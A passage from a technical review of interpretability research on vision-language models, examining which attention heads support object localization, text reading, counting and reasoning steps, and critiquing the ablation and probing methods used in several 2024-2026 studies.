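$$\Theta_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in K} \alpha_{l,h}(t, j)$$

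Here $Q$ is the set of output tokens, $K$ is the set of image tokens that overlap the correct box, and $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $l$ from token $t$ to token $j$. Park and colleagues averaged the score over 200 examples and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. They then set the outputs of these heads to zero, starting with the highest-scoring.

| Accuracy on RefCOCO (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
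|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 86.2 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| Top 3 heads removed | 83.5 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Top 5 removed | 79.3 | 84.1 | 50.7 | 83.6 |
| Top 10 removed | 9.7 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 64.5 |
| Top 20 removed | 7.5 | 20.4 | 8.8 | 32.1 |
| 20 random heads removed | 86.1 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

Removing three heads lowered these models' accuracy by 0.9 to 4.6 points. Removing twenty, which is 2.6% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B, ruined grounding in most of these models. Accuracy also collapsed in the seven other models that Park and colleagues tested, which include Phi-4-reasoning-vision from 2026. Grounding therefore depends on more than three heads, but still on a small fraction of the total.

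After the retrieval heads were removed, the models still wrote valid boxes but mostly put them in the wrong place, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The random heads are a weaker control than they could be, because Park and colleagues drew them from the whole model. All twenty retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B are in five of its 28 layers. Removing twenty other heads from those five layers would show how much of the effect depends on which layers the heads are in.

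The sudden drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, from 79.3% with five heads removed to 9.7% with ten, has at least two possible explanations. Several heads may carry the same information, so accuracy falls only when few of them remain. Alternatively, the sixth to tenth heads may matter more than the first five, since the heads are ranked by attention, not importance. Removing only the sixth to tenth heads would help distinguish these explanations.

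When Park and colleagues removed heads selected with Kang and colleagues' method, it did much less damage than removing the same number of visual retrieval heads. The comparison somewhat favors the retrieval heads, because selecting them uses the correct boxes and Kang and colleagues' method doesn't. Park and colleagues also chose their scoring method from eight options, largely by how much accuracy fell on RefCOCO when they removed the top heads.

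The methods also differ in which tokens they use to score attention. Kang and colleagues used the end of the phrase, before the model starts its answer, while Park and colleagues usually used the answer itself. When Park and colleagues scored attention from the prompt instead, removing the top 20 heads left Qwen3-VL-8B with an accuracy of 51.1%, compared with 20.4% for their usual method. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the heads chosen by either method reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. Some models may therefore use partly different heads to interpret the phrase and to write the coordinates.

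### Similar positions in different models

Utintu and colleagues located the grounding heads in five models. In the three that use Vicuna as their language model, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, most of these heads were 35% to 45% of the way through the layers. In the two DeepSeek-VL models they were deeper, at 50% to 65%. Their position hardly changed between sketches of single objects and sketches of whole scenes. On average, the two kinds of sketch shared 5.4 of their ten most frequently selected heads, compared with less than one expected by chance.

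Utintu and colleagues attribute the difference in depth to the language model. But the three Vicuna models also share a CLIP vision encoder, while the DeepSeek models use one based on SigLIP, so the vision encoder could explain the difference just as well.

Park and colleagues separated these two factors by comparing models that share a language model but have different vision encoders. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B both build on Qwen2.5-7B, and they share 15 of the top 20 heads on their published RefCOCO lists. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both build on Qwen3-8B, share 18 of 20. Models also performed worse after losing the heads identified in their partner. In a third pair, built on Llama 3, this removal cut accuracy from 68.8% to 0% in Magma-8B and from 85.8% to 5.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. These results are strong evidence that the language model largely determines which heads play this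 role.

Kang and colleagues may have numbered the layers from zero, although they describe L14 as the 14th layer. Utintu and colleagues place the most frequently selected layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B at 0.452 of the model's depth. This equals 14/31, the position of layer 14 if the 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31. The 14th layer would be at 13/31, or 0.419. Alternatively, Kang and colleagues may have numbered the layers from one, and the next layer may be the one selected most often for sketches. It would be sensible to look at a head's attention map before removing it by number.

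The sketches show another limit of localization heads. When Utintu and colleagues asked LLaVA about parts that weren't in the drawing, none of its answers mentioned that a part was missing. One answer placed the stamens of an alarm clock at the top of the clock. Their grounding method always marks the top 20% of patches, so it returns a region even when there is nothing to find. Kang and colleagues' method has the same problem because some patches are always above average.

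### Identifying an object and locating it

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model first identifies an object and then determines its extent. The study ranks heads separately for classification and localization by their estimated contribution to the answer. The most important heads for the two tasks had little overlap. Removing the localization heads lowered localization accuracy much more than removing heads with estimated contributions near zero, but removing the classification heads also lowered it substantially.

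The result suggests that locating an object depends on information about what it is. However, heads with scores near zero are a weak control, because they contribute little by definition. Removing heads that are important for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, would be a harder test. Removal also can't establish the order of the two steps, which would require showing that information about identity appears in earlier layers than information about extent.

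*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses the same kind of ranking to compare localization with judging spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Performance on each task fell most when the heads ranked most important for it were removed, which is better evidence of specialization than a comparison with unimportant heads. However, removing the localization heads also sharply reduced accuracy on spatial relations.

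The errors after such removals can be hard to notice because the model can still answer fluently. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the heads that contributed most to processing the image led a model to give plausible but wrong answers, such as naming a common type of object instead of the one in the picture. With 50 heads removed, its captions relied heavily on generic phrases.

### Attention during long reasoning

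Models often answer visual questions less accurately when the prompt asks them to reason step by step. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, attribute this to attention that spreads away from the relevant part of the image. They used TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photos, and measured the ratio

$$\mathrm{RRAR} = \frac{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} a_j}$$

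where $B$ is the set of image tokens in the relevant region and $V$ is the set of all image tokens. If relevant patches get an average weight of 0.003 and the average over the whole image is 0.001, the ratio is 3.

Across the models, the ratio was higher for questions they answered correctly. Both the ratio and accuracy were lower when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. The ratio was highest when the prompt told the model to focus on the relevant region. These are correlations, and a hard question could both lower accuracy and scatter attention.

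Peng and colleagues measured the ratio from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The result shows that a request for reasoning changes the model's attention at the start, but not that attention spreads as the reasoning gets longer. Showing that would require measuring the ratio at each step of the answer.

To find the heads that process the image, Peng and colleagues used two measures that resemble those of Kang and colleagues. One is the average attention per image token, divided by the average over all tokens. The other is the entropy of attention over individual image tokens:

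$$H_{\text{img}} = -\sum_{i \in V} \tilde{a}_i \ln \tilde{a}_i$$

where $\tilde{a}_i$ is the share of the head's image attention that goes to token $i$. Unlike spatial entropy, this formula ignores which patches are neighbors. If a head divides its attention equally among 16 patches, $H_{\text{img}}$ is 2.77 whether the patches form one block or lie scattered across the image. Spatial entropy would be 0 for the block and 2.77 for 16 isolated patches.

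Peng and colleagues looked for heads with high image attention and low entropy. In all five models, these two measures are positively correlated, with a coefficient above 0.9. Heads that attend more to the image therefore usually spread their attention more widely, and the heads they were looking for are exceptions to the trend. Peng and colleagues present the correlation as support for their choice, but the selected heads' high RRAR is better support because that measure uses the true location of the relevant region.

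The removal test also supports the selection. Peng and colleagues stopped the selected heads from attending to the image and measured accuracy on TextVQA.

| Accuracy on TextVQA (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 87.6 | 86.9 | 90.4 |
| Selected heads blocked | 24.3 | 40.5 | 42.3 |
| Random heads blocked | 83.4 | 87.0 | 88.8 |

The random heads came from the same layers in equal numbers, so their position in the model can't explain the difference. But the test blocked ten heads in every layer of the largest model and five in every layer of the two smaller ones, which comes to 140 heads in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The result confirms that the model needs some of its image-focused heads to read text in photos, but it doesn't show that a few would be enough.

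Peng and colleagues then tried to improve answers by refocusing attention. Their method combines the maps of the selected heads to estimate the relevant region, increases those heads' attention to it while the model writes, and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same. On three benchmarks with four models, accuracy rose in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest gain was from 66.7% to 74.0%, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, which tests whether models describe things that aren't in the image. The other nine gains were 2 points or less. Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy on HaloQuest fell from 69.2% to 68.1%.

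Refocusing attention helped less consistently than it should have if scattered attention were the main reason that reasoning hurts visual answers. The method may have picked the wrong region in some images, or the models may have attended to the right region but used its contents incorrectly. Applying the same adjustment with the true region from TextVQA would distinguish between these explanations.

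## Which other visual tasks depend on particular heads?

Between 2024 and 2026, several studies searched the language model inside vision-language models for heads that attend to images in general, read text in them, support particular steps of reasoning, or count objects. The studies score heads in different ways, and this affects both which heads they find and what removing those heads can show.

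### Heads that attend to the image

Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, looked for "visual heads" in nine LLaVA models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, built on language models from the Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. They gave the models 5,700 counting questions from the PointQA dataset, each with a single digit from 1 to 7 as its answer, and recorded how much of each head's attention went to the image tokens when the model produced the digit.

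This measure gave different patterns on other benchmarks, so they added a second one for how concentrated the attention is. If $H$ is the entropy of a head's attention over $N$ tokens, the concentration is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 N}$$

A head that spreads its attention equally over 576 tokens scores 0, one that divides it equally among 16 of them scores 0.56, and one that attends to a single token scores 1. The final score of head $h$ in layer $l$ combines concentration with the attention $\alpha_{l,h,j}$ to each image token $j$:

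$$\mathrm{Score}(l,h) = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{l,h,j}\,\big(1 + C \cdot f(l)\big), \qquad f(l) = \frac{k}{l+\epsilon} + a e^{-bl}$$

The function $f$ raises the scores of early heads, which tend to spread their attention over the whole image. The main text gives no values for $k$, $a$ and $b$. It also numbers layers from zero, so the first fraction is $k/\epsilon$ in the first layer, which is very large if $\epsilon$ is tiny. Most of the top-ranked heads could then come from the first layer.

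Models built on the same language model had similar visual heads, with correlations above 0.8. This agrees with Park and colleagues' later finding that the language model largely determines which heads locate objects. The correlation between language model families was below 0.1, and Bi and colleagues conclude that the families have distinctly different visual heads. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Mistral and Vicuna could have equally many visual heads in the same layers and still show a low correlation.

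Training and the wording of the question also affected how much heads attended to the image. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, almost all heads attended more to the image than in LLaVA-1.5, partly because the newer model turns an image into about 1,500 tokens instead of 576. Naming an object in the question increased the image attention of some heads, such as head 12 in layer 30, but drawing a box around the object changed little.

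Bi and colleagues tested the heads by dividing the layers into three equal stages and removing 20 heads from one stage at a time. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMBench (general multiple-choice questions), POPE and Q-Bench (low-level image properties).

| Heads removed | MMBench loss (points) | POPE loss | Q-Bench loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 20 highest-scoring | 24.4 | 28.2 | 20.9 |
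| Early, 20 random | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Middle, 20 highest-scoring | 11.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Middle, 20 random | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Late, 20 highest-scoring | 6.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Late, 20 random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Because the random heads come from the same stage, depth alone can't explain why the high-scoring heads matter more. The two models may have been swapped in the paper, since the starting accuracies listed here for LLaVA-1.5 on MMBench and POPE appear under LLaVA-1.6 in another table. The losses are similar in both models, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which model is which.

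A second experiment removed more heads from the early stage, but its results are harder to trust. Removing the top 50 from LLaVA-1.6 lowered accuracy on POPE from 85.3% to about 10%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers, which suggests general damage and not just a loss of vision. The comparison with lower-ranked heads also contains what look like copying errors, because the reported drops on POPE and Q-Bench from removing 50 of them match those from removing the top 10 to the second decimal.

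### Heads that read text in images

Reading text offers a clearer test, because the correct answer is at a known place in the image. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, took tasks in which a model has to find a number or sentence hidden in a long text, and turned the text into 2 to 12 images. They marked the image patches that overlap the answer and checked each head's attention whenever the model wrote a token of the answer. A head gets credit for the token if its most attended patch is one of the marked ones:

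$$\text{OCR score} = \frac{\text{answer tokens for which the head gets credit}}{\text{all answer tokens}}$$

To count as an optical character recognition (OCR) head, a head has to score above 0.1 on average and in at least 120 of 1,200 examples. If the answer is 1234 and a head attends to marked patches while the model writes three of the digits, it scores 0.75. The head doesn't have to attend to the digit being written, so one that attended only to the digit 1 while the model wrote all four digits would still score 1.0.

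Baek and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads. DocVQA and its multi-page version contain questions about scanned documents, while Natural Questions and HotpotQA use only plain text.

| F1 score | DocVQA | Multi-page DocVQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unchanged | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| Top 10 OCR heads masked | 73.9 | 66.7 | 59.0 | 49.7 |
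| Top 20 OCR heads masked | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| 20 random heads masked | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, unchanged | 39.1 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| Top 10 OCR heads masked | 30.0 | 25.1 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| Top 20 OCR heads masked | 24.2 | 20.7 | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| 20 random heads masked | 38.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 | 33.5 |

Masking 20 OCR heads severely hurt both document tasks but barely affected the plain-text tasks, so the models could still use language. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, masking the top 10 OCR heads did no more harm than masking 10 random heads, which left scores of 74.2 and 66.6 on the document tasks. As with the heads that locate objects, other heads may compensate until too few remain.

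Another result suggests that some OCR heads respond to the shapes of characters. In Qwen2-VL-7B, four of the five highest-scoring heads for "1" are also in the top five for "i", and "9", "g" and "q" have three of their top five heads in common.

These tests don't show whether OCR heads matter for images without text. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-4B. They ranked 720 heads by the ratio of their attention on text regions to their attention on background, then set the outputs of the 93 most text-focused heads to zero. Reading accuracy fell by 8.2 points, while accuracy on a counting benchmark rose by 5.0. Zeroing 93 random heads instead lowered reading accuracy by an average of 2.1 points and counting accuracy by 6.8.

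The contrast supports a specialized role for these heads, but the model kept most of its reading ability without them. Steinberg and Gal lowered reading accuracy much more, by up to 69.6 points, when they removed a few directions from the residual stream at a single layer. They found these directions by comparing the model's vectors for images containing text with its vectors for the same images with the text erased. Ranking heads by attention therefore probably misses much of what carries information about the text.

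Selecting heads by their output gives a different set. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, placed random English words on photos and asked four models to transcribe them. They applied the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to each head's output to get next-token probabilities, then scored each head by the average probability it gave to the correct word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages, the models could no longer do the task. Most of these heads are in late layers, but removing the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

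The heads that read text in images also process other visual content. When Feucht and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-2B about an animal in a picture, its two highest-scoring heads attended to a mouse instead of the subtitles. Forcing the selected heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers". The researchers call these "verbalization heads" because they turn many kinds of image content into words.

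A label like "OCR head" therefore doesn't show that a head is used only for reading, because a search that tests only reading will give that label to any head reading depends on. The finding may not apply to Baek and colleagues' heads, though. The four heads that "1" and "i" share are in layers 2, 3, 14 and 17 of a 28-layer model, so they may help find or recognize characters before later heads produce the word.

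When OCR heads are removed, the resulting mistakes can look like ordinary text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) gives examples from MinerU2.5, a model specialized in reading documents. With 20 OCR heads removed, the model wrote "twelve" instead of "eleven" and filled a table cell with "Allowed" instead of "Forbidden".

### Heads for steps of reasoning

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, applied one method to a wider range of tasks. They had GPT-4.1 break benchmark questions into simpler subquestions and assign each one a function. After human checks, their dataset, CogVision, contained 5,744 subquestions from 1,409 questions. The eight functions are:

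- low-level visual reception, such as recognizing colors and shapes
- high-level visual reception, such as recognizing objects and scenes
- visual knowledge recall
- understanding information in text
- language knowledge recall
- math reasoning, including counting
- inference
- decision-making

One question in the dataset asks for the odds ratio of a medical study. The model has to read four numbers from a table (high-level visual reception), recall the formula (language knowledge recall), calculate the result (math reasoning) and pick the matching option (decision-making).

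Jiang and colleagues tested two models each from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma families. They averaged each head's output over the most informative tokens of the model's answer, then trained a separate linear probe for each head and function. Each probe was trained to distinguish correct answers that involve the function from an equal number that involve other functions, so guessing gives 0.5 accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of the heads scored above 0.9 across all eight functions. The share was about 2% each for math reasoning and high-level visual reception, and below 1% for each of the others.

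For each function, they then suppressed the 10% of heads whose probes performed best and compared the effect with that of suppressing a random 10%. The table shows averages over five runs for one function, with answers scored by automatic measures of text similarity.

| High-level visual reception, accuracy (%) | Random 10% suppressed | Top 10% suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 88.8 | 76.6 |
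| InternVL3-8B | 91.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma, smaller model | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma, larger model | 38.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5 | 73.8 |

Suppressing the selected heads hurt performance more than suppressing random ones in every model, but the size of the difference varied widely. For math reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy was 89.8% with random heads suppressed and zero with the selected heads suppressed. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 72.9% and 72.6%. Jiang and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant in nearly all cases, but at least 11 of their 48 tests have p-values above 0.05.

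The results on other benchmarks are also less consistent than the paper claims. It reports that suppressing visual heads on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and math heads on CLEVR-Math significantly reduced accuracy in all models. On OK-VQA, accuracy fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but changed by at most 3 points in the other five models. On CLEVR-Math, it collapsed in two models, fell by 11 points in a third and rose from 20% to 29% in InternVL3-2B.

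### Does a CogVision score belong to the head?

The probe receives more than the head's output. Jiang and colleagues also give it the average output of all heads in the same layer, because earlier work suggested that functions vary with depth. For head $m$ in layer $l$, the probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\langle \theta_1, \bar{x}_l^m \rangle + \langle \theta_2, \bar{x}_l \rangle\big)$$

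where $\bar{x}_l^m$ is the head's output and $\bar{x}_l$ the layer average. If $\theta_1$ is zero, the probe ignores the head and uses only the layer. So if the layer average alone allows an accuracy of 0.85, every head in that layer can score about 0.85, even one whose own output contains nothing relevant. A head that does carry information could rank lower because it is in a less informative layer.

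Jiang and colleagues chose math heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B both with and without the layer average. Suppressing the top 10% of heads chosen without it left accuracy at 85.4%, compared with 92.7% for random heads. When the average was included, accuracy fell to 2.4%, compared with 87.8% for random heads. They take the larger effect as a reason to include the average. But the first result also means that the heads whose own outputs best identified math answers were mostly dispensable, at least for this function.

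A probe can also reach high accuracy by detecting something other than the function. In both of the dataset's printed examples, the answer to the decision-making subquestion begins with an option letter, "B:", so a head that represents option letters could be mistaken for a decision-making head. The researchers checked that the functions' subquestions have similar wording and length, but a probe that reads the model's answers could use differences between the answers.

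### Does suppressing a tenth of the heads do general damage?

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10% of the heads is 78, or nearly three layers' worth. Suppressing a random 10% usually did little, so the number of heads alone can't explain the results, but their positions might. The layer average raises or lowers the scores of all heads in a layer together, so the selected heads could be concentrated in a few layers, while random heads are spread across the model. Suppressing random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would test this.

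Examples of failed answers give mixed evidence on whether suppressing heads removes a specific function or damages the model more generally. With the heads for understanding text suppressed, one model replied "Your answer here", apparently copying a placeholder from the prompt, which looks like general damage. In another case, suppressing math heads led a model to list three purple cylinders, count them as two, and then correctly add six to get eight. The miscount fits the heads' function well, since CogVision includes counting under math reasoning.

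Jiang and colleagues tested one function after suppressing the heads of another, which is a better control than suppressing random heads. For example, they tested visual knowledge recall after suppressing the heads for language knowledge recall. Performance fell more when they suppressed the function's own heads. The same procedure selected both sets of heads, so this difference is good evidence for some specialization. But the sets can still be in different layers, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads belong to more than one function.

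Another experiment suggests that the functions are less separate. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B only on subquestions it had originally answered correctly. Suppressing the heads for language knowledge recall lowered its accuracy on math reasoning from 100% to 16.7%, and suppressing the heads for low-level visual reception lowered it to 27.3%. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

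That is plausible, because the model received its own earlier answers as input, and a wrong formula would spoil the calculation. But general damage to the model would produce the same result. Giving the model correct earlier answers would distinguish the two explanations. If wrong earlier answers were the cause, suppressing knowledge heads should then do little harm to the calculation.

The researchers also tested the effect of strengthening the selected heads rather than suppressing them. Accuracy on visual knowledge recall in InternVL3-8B rose from 88.5% to 91.7%, which is only three more correct answers out of 96. Performance on some other functions and models fell, so these results add little support for the labels.

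### Heads that count

*Counting Circuits* finds the heads important for counting by activation patching, using pairs of images with similar layouts but different numbers of black dots. For example, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes an image of three dots, the method replaces one head's output with that head's output for an image of five dots. It then measures how far the model's answer scores shift from "three" toward "five". A head counts as important if the difference between the two scores changes by more than 0.05, and 43 of the 784 heads meet this threshold.

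The study converts the heads' outputs into words to find out what the heads contribute. It trains one conversion per layer, shared by all the layer's heads, because training a separate one for each head can make almost any head look informative. With separate conversions, the top word matched the model's answer in 40.5% of cases on average across heads, versus 15.7% with shared ones.

The study mainly distinguishes two groups of heads. Cross-modal routing heads give more than 50% of their attention to the image but don't directly encode the count. Counting aggregation heads usually attend less to the image, but their top decoded word is the correct number in more than 10% of cases.

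| Head | Importance | Share of attention on the image | Top word is the correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| L26H24 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| L26H25 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| L18H10 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| L16H1 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| L22H13 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| L19H23 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The first three heads clearly fit the aggregation group, and L18H10 and L16H1 fit the routing group. L22H13 and L19H23 meet both thresholds, although L19H23 is the study's main example of a routing head. The researchers also used the other decoded words to classify heads, so the boundary between the groups depends partly on judgment.

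A test of whole layers supports the order of the two steps. Overwriting the image tokens could change the answer until about layer 15. After that, the last token of the prompt became more important, with the largest effect at layer 23. Information about the count therefore seems to move from the image to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, before the heads in layer 26 write the number.

It is less clear how much the model needs these heads. The study reports changes in answer scores, and a shift of 0.05 may not change any answers. It does not report accuracy after removing the routing or aggregation heads as a group. The scores are also hard to reconcile, because the 20th head in the published ranking has an importance of 0.054, which would leave 23 heads between 0.050 and 0.054. According to the ranking's caption, its scores come from removing heads, not overwriting them, so the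 two figures may come from different tests.

The evidence is weaker for two more specialized labels. L26H8 is labeled as detecting whether any object is present because its output decodes to "1" whenever an object is present. L23H19 is labeled as estimating difficulty because its output decodes to words such as "unnecessary" for one dot and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger numbers. These words may come from the decoding rather than from anything the model uses. The study also gives two different figures, 32.9% and 17%, for how often L23H19's top word is the correct count.

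Some heads used for counting are also used for other visual tasks. The researchers replaced heads' outputs with averages and listed the 20 most important heads for each task. The lists for counting and for tasks that require more reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 0.33, which means they shared at least 10 heads. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. The list for recognizing colors overlapped little with the others.

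In the same study, training on simple synthetic images and sharpening the attention of the important heads also improved counting. On realistic generated images, training alone raised accuracy from 73.5% to 79.8%. Teaching selected layers to focus on the objects raised it to 82.3%, and adjusting individual heads brought it to 84.8%. Only the last step depends on the labels of individual heads, and the study doesn't compare it with adjusting random heads.

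The formula for that step multiplies a head's attention scores, before they become weights, by 1.2 times the head's importance. With the published importances, this factor is always below 1, which would spread attention out instead of sharpening it, so the researchers presumably rescaled the importances first.

### What "sparse" means in each study

Most of these studies describe the relevant heads as sparse, but their percentages measure different things.

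| Study | What qualifies a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | A high rank for attention to the image | No cutoff |
| Baek and colleagues | Attention to the answer's text, with a score above 0.1 | 91.3% more heads than in the plain-text version |
| Feucht and colleagues | A high rank for writing the correct word | 10%, chosen by the effect of removal |
| Jiang and colleagues | Probe accuracy above 0.9 | Under 7% for eight functions |
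| *Counting Circuits* | An effect on the answer's score above 0.05 | 5.5% |

Baek and colleagues call OCR heads "less sparse" because more heads pass their threshold when the task uses images of text than when it uses plain text. The share was 3% to 6% for plain text, so it would be very roughly 6% to 11% for images, which is close to what other researchers call sparse.

CogVision's removal test suppresses 78 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but at most 7 of the model's heads (fewer than 1%) have a probe accuracy above 0.9 for inference. The test therefore can't show that these few heads are the ones that matter.

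*SparseMM* (2025) reports that fewer than 5% of heads are visually active, and saves memory by storing less information for the rest. A head is dispensable for this purpose if the model works well enough without that head's full memory, even if the head still contributes something.

A few heads can also be essential without capturing most of the relevant information. In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026), the top 15 heads captured 14.4% of the critical visual tokens in a LLaVA model and 25.6% in a Qwen model. Masking the top 30 still reduced accuracy on long documents to below 7.

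*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) uses no fixed threshold and instead measures the smallest share of heads that accounts for half of the total positive score. If one head out of ten scores 0.5 and the other nine add up to 0.5, that share is 10%. This makes models easier to compare, although the result still depends on how the heads are scored and on the length of the input. Only 60% of the image-retrieval heads selected with inputs of 8,000 tokens were also selected at 128,000.

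## Does a head that looks at the right place pass on what is there?

Most searches for heads in vision-language models, including the one for localization heads, select heads by their attention maps, but later layers receive only a head's output. Two recent studies therefore examined the outputs too. One trained small retrievers to identify an image from a head's output, and the other described head outputs with words from the model's vocabulary.

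### How attention can mislead

A position with a high attention weight may contribute little to the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector that each position adds, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j \rVert$, instead of the weight $a_{ij}$ alone. Suppose a head gives one patch a weight of 0.6 and another a weight of 0.1. If their transformed vectors $W_O W_V x_j$ have lengths of 0.2 and 4, the first patch adds a vector of length 0.12 and the second adds one of length 0.4, even though the attention map would highlight the first.

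Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, tested whether the heads that attend most to the image are also the most important. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photo. Blocking one head at a time had little effect, probably because other heads compensated. They therefore blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

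$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Here $x$ records which heads are intact (1) or blocked (0), $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score of the correct word, and $\theta$ contains each head's estimated contribution. The predictions fit well, with a correlation above 0.88 in every model. But a head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image.

Kim and colleagues may have missed a relationship between a head's attention to the image and its importance because they averaged attention over all the text tokens, about 20 in total. They also found that image information flows mainly to the last few tokens, which spell "ASSISTANT:", and a head that attends to the image only from those tokens would have a low average. Attention was a better guide to which patches matter, with a correlation of 0.70 between a patch's attention weight and its estimated contribution in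 LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Attention to the right object doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 wrong answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave when asked whether an object was present. In about 15% of them, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. Conversely, attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also found that models often attend to the right evidence but still answer incorrectly. Highlighting that evidence improved their answers, so the attention contained useful information that the models had not fully used.

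Still, heads selected by where they attend can also matter for questions that don't ask for a location. Park, Choi and colleagues selected visual retrieval heads by their attention to the correct box, then removed 20 of them from Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on questions about attributes such as color fell from 74.8% to 51.0%, while removing 20 random heads left it at 74.3%. The retrieval heads may pass on the color itself, or only its location for later heads to use. The researchers acknowledge that their attention scores show where evidence comes from, not what the heads read out.

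### Pointer heads

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured where a head attends and what it passes on, using the same task for both. Their test, ICIR-MCQ, gives a model five or six photos separated by unrelated passages of text. The model must choose which of four captions describes the photo that contains, for example, a zebra. Only one photo contains a zebra, but all four captions mention one, so the model has to find the right photo and compare it with the captions. The test has 6,000 examples, built from photos in the COCO dataset.

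The researchers studied InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, each in a version with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. All four models have 1,152 heads. The researchers scored each head at the last mention of the category, which is in the fourth caption. If $a_{pj}$ is the attention from that position $p$ to token $j$, the head's score for image $i$ is

$$m_i = \sum_{j \in \text{image } i} a_{pj}$$

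The head is correct if the target photo has the highest score. Guessing would be right 18.3% of the time. The median head was barely better, at 19.8% to 21.7%, but the best head in each model was right 86.6% to 92.2% of the time. The researchers call the high-scoring heads pointer heads. Most are in the middle layers.

Park, Yu and colleagues describe the weights in this calculation as a proxy for the ones the model uses. They recomputed the weights from the direct outputs of the query and key matrices. Models of this type normally add information about token positions after applying those matrices, so the score probably leaves that information out.

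The best pointer head was L21H10 (numbered from zero) in all four models. The researchers tested whether it works on other questions with the benchmark from *Visual Haystacks* (2024). A typical question asks whether the image that contains a sofa also contains a bottle. With ten images to choose from, L21H10 attended most to the one the question was about in 78.7% to 83.6% of cases, depending on the model.

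Separate retrieval models did worse on the same images. CLIP found the right one in 57.3% of cases, SigLIP in 64.9% and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B in 75.1%. These models summarize each image in one vector, whereas L21H10 can compare the word with every patch, so the gap doesn't show that the head's model learned retrieval better. The result does show that L21H10 works with a different kind of question, but *Visual Haystacks* also uses COCO photos, so other kinds of picture remain untested.

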